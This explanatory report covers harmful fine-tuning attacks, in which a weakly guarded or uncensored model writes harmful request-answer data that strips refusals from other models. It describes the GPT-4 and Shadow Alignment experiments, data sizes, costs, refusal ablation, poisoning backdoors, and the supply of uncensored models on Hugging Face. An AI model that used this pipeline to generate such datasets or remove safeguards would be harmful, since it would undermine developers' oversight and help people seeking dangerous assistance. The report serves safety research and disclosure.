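# Using the least-guarded AI model to write the data that removes other models' safeguards

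## How can one model's output undo another model's safeguards?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. Further training on a small set of harmful requests paired with answers that comply often makes a model stop refusing, even on requests that were not in the set. A person could write those answers, but a second language model with weaker safeguards can write them faster and in any quantity. One developer's weakly guarded model can therefore help someone remove the safeguards from other developers' models.

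### Safety training and fine-tuning

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, harmful or not. In safety training, developers then show it examples of refusals, or reward it for responses that human raters prefer, until it refuses harmful requests. The refusals it learns are rather uniform. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

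Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Most of it is mundane: a bank might fine-tune a model on its own customer letters. Each example pairs a request $x$ with a desired answer $y$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers, also called weights, that make up the model) to shrink this quantity:

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

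Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. Reducing the sum makes the supplied answer more probable. The expression doesn't depend on what the answer is about, so it treats a harmful answer the same way as a customer letter.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so people can fine-tune it on their own or rented hardware. To fine-tune a closed model, a customer has to upload a dataset to the company, which runs the training and lets the customer use the result without handing over the weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. The business model still exists, though,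 and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a defence built for providers that sell fine-tuning on customers' data.

Developers can't withdraw a flawed open-weight model, because they can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month. Developers often add filters around a model to block harmful inputs and outputs, but anyone running the model on their own machine can switch them off.

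An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Anyone can download such models from the same public sites as the originals. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), reports a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The two uncensored models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### Generator, dataset and target

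One model, the generator, writes answers to harmful requests. Someone then combines the requests and answers into a harmful dataset and fine-tunes another model, the target, on it, which removes the target's safeguards.

Developers commonly train one model on text written by another, known as synthetic data, because it is faster and cheaper to produce than human writing. One common use is distillation, which Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the transfer of skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" that trains on the teacher's outputs. Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when rivals distil them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

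Distillation normally trains a weaker model on a stronger model's output, since the aim is to pass on ability. When the aim is to remove safeguards, the generator can be weaker than the target, because the target learns a readiness to comply, which doesn't depend on the generator being more capable.

A model that has lost its own safeguards can also generate the data used to remove another model's. To compare models with and without safety training token by token, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to their 330 test requests. They got them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests because its safeguards had already been removed.

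Only text passes from the generator to the target, so the two models can come from different companies, have different designs and be released years apart. Once the dataset exists, withdrawing the generator doesn't stop the data from being used. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working-out, before the final answer. A generator of this kind can supply both, so the target trains on the trace as well as the answer.

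### Counting the damage

Researchers mostly measure the loss of safeguards by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment tested 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and used another model, GPT-4, to judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to about 5 requests (1.5%) before the attack and about 290 (87.9%) after brief fine-tuning on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers.

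The rate depends on the test requests and the judge, so figures from different papers are not exactly comparable. Half-refusals, which warn that a request is dangerous but supply the content anyway, are a particular problem. They made up 15% of all responses in the *CTC Sentinel* test, and a judge that looked only for an apology in the first sentence would count them all as refusals.

### Why a few hundred examples are enough

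Several research groups reported the effect independently in the autumn of 2023. Among them, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20 in OpenAI fees. They noted that developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning, while the attack used at most 100. The retrained models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were absent from the examples.

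In comparing the two, how much of the model's behaviour has to change may matter more than the number of examples, and there is good evidence that little has to change. In 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, apparently because text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. The team also compared safety-trained models with their versions without safety training on harmful answers, and found the difference concentrated in the first few tokens.

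This explains why the attack works so quickly. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening, so the first few terms in the sum above are large, and training pushes hardest on those terms. In the run with 100 harmful pairs, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

In newer work, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on harmful code and examined 32 test requests for which it still assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal. It went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them, so the damage extends beyond the first words. Safety training can also reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and the effect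 persists deep into the response.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a device for compressing all its training data at once. Pretraining data vastly outweighs safety data, so when new training disturbs the model, it gives up its fit to the small dataset long before its fit to the large one. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one:

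$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$F$ is the pull, $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ (the stiffness of its spring), and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how far the model's behaviour drifts from that dataset. If the safety data is a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, the model drifts a thousand times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. The theory also predicts that a more thoroughly safety-trained model will revert faster, which Ji and colleagues observed across models of several types and sizes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, reports that training a model away from its safety behaviour consistently gives lower training loss than training it towards that behaviour.

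The derivation relies on strong simplifications, such as a vocabulary of two tokens, so the thousandfold figure is best read as an illustration. Elasticity also probably doesn't fully explain how the safeguards are lost. If fine-tuning only pulled Llama-2-7B back towards pretraining, the model should return to roughly the 68.6% of its base version, but six updates took it to 87.9%. The harmful examples seem to teach compliance as well as undo refusal.

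The attack needs to teach a model little about harm itself. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful pairs each, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful test requests. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers trained new classifiers after the attack, the result shows that the information survives, but not whether the original safety mechanism does. Consistent with this, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten synthetic examples quickly damaged the internal structure that supports refusal in a Llama model, and that general forgetting does not explain the damage.

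### Compliance and capability

Compliance is a model's willingness to answer a harmful request, and capability is its ability to answer well. Suppose someone asks two models a dangerous chemistry question. A small uncensored model answers but gets the chemistry wrong, while a large, well-guarded model could get it right but refuses. The person has gained very little from either. But if the person can fine-tune the large model on the small model's answers, they may end up with a model that is both able and willing to answer.

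In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama models complied with dangerous requests about biology and how accurately they answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then multiplied the two results. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for a model with one billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion. With safeguards, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Removing the safeguards, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful pairs or by other methods, raised compliance to as much as 95% and left accuracy about the same.

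Taking 5% and 95% as round figures for every model, the products look like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, safeguards removed | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Large, safeguards intact | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Large, safeguards removed | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The product is a crude measure. Guessing alone would score 25% on questions with four options, and knowing facts about biology is some way from giving usable instructions. Still, it shows where the danger in the chain comes from. Fifty-one answers cannot hold much biology, and the knowledge in the final model is knowledge the target had all along. (The 51 answers were of high quality, so this experiment does not settle how poor a generator's answers can be before the method fails.)

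OpenAI made the same distinction between removing refusals and adding dangerous skill when it tested gpt-oss before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) easily removed refusals by rewarding the model for complying, which brought refusals to near 0% without lowering its score on a general science test. To add skill, they needed specialist data and OpenAI's own training methods, and the resulting model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly every biology test.

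### Two routes to an unguarded target

Someone may retrain a model on a harmful dataset to remove its refusals. They control the target model because they downloaded it or pay to fine-tune it.

A developer may also remove a model's safeguards without knowing it. Public datasets are large, and many now contain synthetic text. If a permissive model wrote some of that text, a developer who only wants a better customer-service assistant can train on harmful examples that nobody noticed. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider such accidents more common than deliberate attacks. When they mixed harmful examples into a dataset for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the model became more harmful as their share grew, but its accuracy at the intended task barely changed, so a developer who checked only that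 task would see nothing wrong.

The subject of the data is also a poor guide to how much damage it will do. After Tian and colleagues trained a coding model on 300 harmful examples from general topics, it complied with 92% to 98% of requests in three tests of malicious code. Harmful examples about code did less damage. Contamination can also be deliberate. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that a few hundred malicious documents in training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

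Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also erodes safety training, though to a lesser extent. Weakened refusals therefore do not prove that the training data was contaminated.

### Jailbreak prompts and direct editing

A jailbreak prompt is a message worded to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. But a jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user gets the same guarded model, and the company can block the trick once it learns of it. Harmful fine-tuning does change the parameters, and the model then complies with plainly worded harmful requests from anyone who has access to it.

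Direct editing changes a model's parameters without needing a harmful dataset. In the best-known form, which researchers call refusal ablation and hobbyists call "abliteration", the editor finds a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and removes it from the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation left it almost unchanged.

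For a model whose weights are public, there is often a better tool than a harmful dataset. Such datasets matter mainly for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. If the company sells fine-tuning, an outsider can submit text for the model to train on, and an edited open-weight model can write that text. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although its weights never left the company.

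## What happened when a weaker model wrote the training data for GPT-4?

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's refusals were no harder to remove than those of GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model in late 2023. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training.) The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers written by an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 answered 4 of their 59 harmful test requests before the training and 56 afterwards.

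The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, worked with OpenAI, which did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to ordinary customers. They could control only the training data and the number of times the training ran through it.

### The experiment

The team started with 598 harmful requests. Research assistants wrote 78 of them to violate OpenAI's usage policies, and the other 520 came from an earlier research paper. The team set 59 aside for testing and had the Llama model answer the remaining 539. One of the researchers then read the answers and discarded those that weren't harmful, leaving 340 request-and-answer pairs with 87,743 tokens in total, or about 260 per pair. This removed more than a third of the requests, so the dataset reflects the researcher's judgement as well as how often the Llama model complied.

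One author collected responses from the models, and another graded them without knowing which model had written each one. The grader counted the attack as successful if the response was fully harmful, or if it gave the harmful content along with some discouragement. By this measure, the attack success rate rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. Some of the test requests were fairly mild. The four that the original GPT-4 answered asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails promoting payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme.

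The team also trained GPT-4 on smaller random samples of the data. With a tenth of the data, a little over 30 pairs, close to 100% of responses were still harmful, although more of them included discouragement.

Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the process would cost less than $245. Writing the requests accounted for $135 and fine-tuning GPT-4 for about $63. Paying people to sort the answers, at eight cents each, would add roughly $43. At the same prices, the Llama model's writing comes to only about $2. The GPT-4 figure is a guess, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning it. The team multiplied the price of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for ordinary use.

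### Why the weaker generator did not make GPT-4 weaker

If GPT-4 had learned to imitate the Llama model in general, its other abilities should have fallen towards the Llama model's level. The team checked this on five standard tests, on which 1 is a perfect score:

| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
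| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

The largest loss was three percentage points, and the retrained GPT-4 stayed well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It even gained slightly on the TruthfulQA measure, probably because a model has to answer a question to be informative.

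The most likely explanation is that the dataset gave GPT-4 very little to unlearn. In all 340 pairs, the answer complied with the request, but none involved school mathematics or exam questions, so training on them did not reward worse answers to such questions.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization is a harmless counterpart to this. *Allspark* (2026) describes it as the study of whether a stronger model can benefit from a weaker supervisor without inheriting the supervisor's limits. But training on another model's data can also weaken a model. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of training data that teaches models to refuse, a small Qwen model lost 22.6 percentage points on reasoning tests after training on data from a small DeepSeek model. GPT-4 kept its abilities after training on one dataset of 340 short answers, but a larger dataset, or one full of the generator's own faulty reasoning,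 might do more damage.

The five tests also measure only harmless skills, so they can't show whether GPT-4's harmful answers were as good as GPT-4 could make them or only as good as the Llama model's. That depends on what knowledge, if any, passes from one model to the other.

### Requests unlike the training data

The 59 test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests, so a high score on them doesn't show that GPT-4 had become generally compliant. The team therefore wrote 16 new requests, meant to be more complex and more dangerous, on subjects including theft, identity-based hatred, suicide and malicious software. The retrained GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly. It refused the other six at first but answered them after a longer conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

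Compliance spread only partly beyond the training examples. The retrained GPT-4 complied with 10 of the 16 unfamiliar requests (63%), well below the 95% on familiar ones. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but the drop is probably real. Zhan and colleagues also write that retrained models tended to refuse requests far from the training data.

Two of the case studies concerned weapons. In one, the authors note that open-source models generally struggled with the task, yet the retrained GPT-4 produced detailed instructions. This suggests that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge. The evidence is weak because it rests on the authors' reading of a single conversation, and they did not report giving the same request to the model that wrote the training data.

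### What OpenAI changed

The team disclosed the results to OpenAI, which added safeguards. When the researchers repeated the experiment, OpenAI was filtering some harmful inputs, which made the attack harder, but their own training examples still got through. These findings date from late 2023 and don't describe the screening that companies use today. Zhan and colleagues published the work at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

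### Shadow Alignment

In October 2023, a month before the GPT-4 result, *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar attack on models whose weights were public. The researchers used 100 harmful pairs and one GPU hour (one hour on a single specialised processor), and retrained eight models from five organisations.

Two OpenAI models wrote the dataset. GPT-4 supplied questions that it would decline to answer. The researchers chose text-davinci-001, an older model, to write the answers because it readily answered sensitive questions. It was a commercial product, and nobody had needed to remove its refusals first. The researchers checked the 100 question-answer pairs by hand and corrected some of the grammar.

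They then put 200 harmful questions to each model, before and after the training:

| Target | Developer | Safety training examples | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Meta | 100,000 | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Meta | 100,000 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | unknown | 25.5% | 99.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B Chat | Baichuan | 200,000 | 18.0% | 98.0% |
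| Baichuan 2 13B Chat | Baichuan | 200,000 | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| InternLM 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 70,000 | 14.0% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | LMSYS | 125,000 | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | 125,000 | 8.0% | 98.5% |

This is better evidence than the GPT-4 study that compliance spreads to new subjects, because the 200 questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malicious software, all of which the team had kept out of the training data. After training in English only, the larger Llama model also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The effect varies by model. In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025), a fine-tuning attack raised the attack success rate of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 2% to 96%, but the same set-up raised Mistral-7B's only from 8% to 78%.

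The models kept their general ability here as well. Averaged over six benchmarks, no model's score fell by more than one point, and InternLM's rose by 2.6. Yang and colleagues used machine-written answers partly because text from a language model is more predictable than human writing, so they expected training on it to disturb a model's other abilities less.

Some evidence suggests that familiar text changes a model less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on human-written answers to harmless questions with models fine-tuned on their own answers to the same questions. The models trained on their own answers ended up much less harmful. If the same is true of training on harmful answers, who writes those answers would affect how harmful the model becomes.

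*Shadow Alignment* can't show that a weaker generator is good enough, because its generator, text-davinci-001, may not have been weaker than the target models. The targets had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the generator, from OpenAI's GPT-3 line, was probably much larger. Of the two experiments, only the one on GPT-4 clearly used a weaker model to write training data for a stronger one.

### The missing comparison between generators

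Neither team tried a second generator. Zhan and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and no later study appears to have trained one target on harmful answers from several generators. This leaves a serious gap in the case that the least-guarded model can undo the safeguards of all the others. Llama 2 70B was among the best open-weight models of its day, so its success is little evidence that a model a tenth of its size, or one that complies with everything but writes badly, would also succeed.

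*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) made this comparison for harmless data. It had 20 generators from seven model families answer instructions, then trained five small models on the results. A generator's own strength was a poor guide to how well its students did. This mildly supports using a weak generator, but following ordinary instructions is a different skill from dropping a refusal.

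Studies disagree on whether larger teachers help in the reverse process, where the generated data teaches a model to refuse. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a small DeepSeek model resisted attacks much better after learning from large external teachers than from its own output. *ThinkSafe* found that larger teachers did not consistently improve the balance between safety and reasoning.

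The closest controlled test is *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), which suggests that a model can pass on its inclinations through training data that looks innocent. It used two versions of the same Qwen model, one inclined to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one inclined to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science questions, and only correct answers went into the training data, which contained no harmful requests. Tang and Yen then trained three smaller student models on each set of answers, one from the Qwen family and two from other families, and gave them management dilemmas in which meeting a business objective risked hurting someone. The Qwen student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious version and 31% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite, another of the students, the figures were 52% and 28%.

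On two tests of willingness to answer harmful requests, however, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference. The experiment couldn't have shown that the generator doesn't matter for refusals, because students had almost no difference in refusal to pick up. The two Qwen versions handled the dilemmas differently but hardly differed in how often they refused. On one of the tests, they complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of requests.

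In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a form of distillation in which one model writes the text and another, the teacher, supplies the token probabilities that the student learns to match. When they kept the same misaligned teacher but changed the text, the student picked up a different amount of the teacher's misbehaviour. In ordinary fine-tuning on a harmful dataset, one model does both jobs, so the effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of the teacher.

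In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) varied the model that generated the training data and kept the model trained on it fixed. Newer generators gave better results. But they were measuring skill at chemistry, and someone had already removed the target model's refusals.

A proper test would take few resources by the field's standards, but it would need careful design. Most attacks use enough data to push compliance close to its maximum, which would hide any difference between generators. *Shadow Alignment* got 93.0% compliance from the larger Llama model with 50 pairs and 99.5% with 100, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that as few as ten harmful examples can remove refusals almost entirely. Sorting the answers by hand, as Zhan and colleagues did, also makes a bad generator look better than it is, because its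 failures are removed before the target model is trained.

Chance is another problem. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes three training runs of one Llama model on the same harmless dataset, differing only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The resulting models complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of harmful requests. With only one run per generator, two equally good generators could differ by that much.

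## Where do permissive models and harmful datasets come from?

Zhan and colleagues used an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B to generate the data for their 2023 attack on GPT-4. The AI security company 10a Labs has since counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, along with 8,164 repackaged copies and 178 malicious datasets (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Other models are permissive without modification because their developers released them with weak safeguards or none. Safety researchers published some of the best-known harmful datasets to make models safer.

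### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates, rejecting 30% as irrelevant. The rest included the originals, copies and datasets, as well as 547 merges, which blend the parameters of an uncensored model with those of other models.

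The count could be too high or too low. A single model classified each item once, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search also missed private collections and other model-sharing sites, including Chinese ones.

Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months. The main cause of the increase was a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. People used it to make more than half of new originals by early 2026. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models with refusals edited out, up from about 600 in 2024.

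Two earlier surveys also tried to measure the supply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of known uncensored models and datasets, then trained a classifier to find others by their links to that set, such as a shared parent model.

| Survey | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
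|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies and models nobody had modified | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with telltale keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |

The surveys counted different things, so these totals can't be read as a trend. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with about 20 million downloads, is a pretrained model from the French company Mistral AI that never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which also describes many ordinary models. Of these figures, 10a Labs's 3,471 is the closest to the number of times someone has deliberately removed a model's safeguards and published the result.

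Sokhansanj's 8,608 pages of uncensored models were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Together they had 43 million recorded downloads, while one popular Qwen model had 38 million. Most uncensored models are small. In the 10a Labs census, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

### Why takedowns fail

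Deleting an uncensored model from Hugging Face often leaves copies of it online. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who remove safeguards also repackage models for redistribution. Redistributors compress a model so it runs on ordinary computers, then post it under their own accounts. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, in various file formats and sometimes on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

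The number of copies per original model varies a lot. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average about two copies each, and some may have none, so a takedown could still work for those.

Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so acting against them would affect far more of the supply than acting against individual producers. There are at least 1,055 producers, and 61% of them published just one model. One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the census, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs writes that those models still exist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

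The copies may also matter less than the census suggests. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5% of the pages but only 10.1% of recorded downloads. But Hugging Face doesn't record downloads from other sites, and 43% of the applications in the 10a Labs census refer to one of those sites in their instructions.

Hugging Face has not tried very hard to remove these models. According to Lin and colleagues, it acts only when users report a model, and just 16.5% of the uncensored models in their study carried its warning label.

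### How often uncensored models comply

Uncensored models don't comply with every request. Sokhansanj put 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj's preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs cites the older figure. GPT-5 judged whether each response complied, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

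Lin and colleagues tested more models, 84 uncensored and 22 ordinary, on 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models complied 69.3% of the time and the ordinary ones 23.1%. The method was cruder, since they counted any reply as compliant unless it contained one of 227 common refusal phrases. The two uncensored models in the CTC Sentinel test were more compliant than the average in either study.

Model size made no consistent difference in Sokhansanj's test, where some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. The subject of the request mattered more. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased or discriminatory content rose least.

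Some of the requests that Sokhansanj classed as unsafe are harmful only by Chinese regulatory standards, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The 80% figure therefore overstates how often the models did something most readers would consider dangerous.

A generator doesn't need to comply every time, because whoever builds the dataset can leave out unusable answers, as Zhan and colleagues did. A typical uncensored model is therefore permissive enough to be a generator. It is less clear whether its answers are good enough, because compliance tests barely measure quality.

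### Criminal and legitimate uses

Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications in public directories and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. Their services included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and help with hacking and writing malicious code. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

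10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware. The other 75% were ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16% each.

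Neither study reports criminals using uncensored models to write training data for other models. The evidence that this works comes from researchers. But someone doing it privately would leave little trace in app directories or on GitHub, so these surveys would probably miss it.

Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers need to write attack code to test defences, and ordinary models sometimes refuse to help. In WYSU's report, the head of an AI security company mentions this use and detecting criminals, while a counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. Safety researchers need them too. Without an uncensored model, Zhan and colleagues would have needed another source of harmful answers to show OpenAI that its fine-tuning service was vulnerable.

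Some people want to remove refusals because they object to what a model refuses. One of the most popular models on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, modified to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. The developer also argues in WYSU's report that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

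This argument is more convincing for political speech than for weapons. But the common methods for removing refusals don't distinguish well between the two, so someone who wants a model to discuss Taiwan freely may publish one that also helps with explosives. Nobody knows how much of the use is legitimate, because people run these models on their own computers, where developers can't see the requests.

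### Models that are permissive as released

Some models assist with harmful tasks even with their original safeguards in place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

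CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or other offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show which models are more permissive.

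These tests measured what the safeguards allowed while they were in place. But CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreak prompts. GLM-5.2's better resistance therefore helps mainly when a company runs the model and keeps the safeguards on. The same has been true of Kimi K3's safeguards since Moonshot published the model's weights on July 27, 2026.

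A model that writes exploits won't necessarily write harmful answers on every subject. In the CTC Sentinel test, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Compliance also ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated purpose of the request. Open-weight models were not always more permissive than closed ones. The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

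Models from different developers can differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues found that, as released, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost no dangerous biology requests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B complied with 43% and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B with 75%. A user who wanted biology answers from the smaller Qwen model would have little need for an uncensored version. Pretrained models are another source, since they have had no safety training.

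### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A generator can be weaker than its target, but a more capable one can write more accurate answers. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

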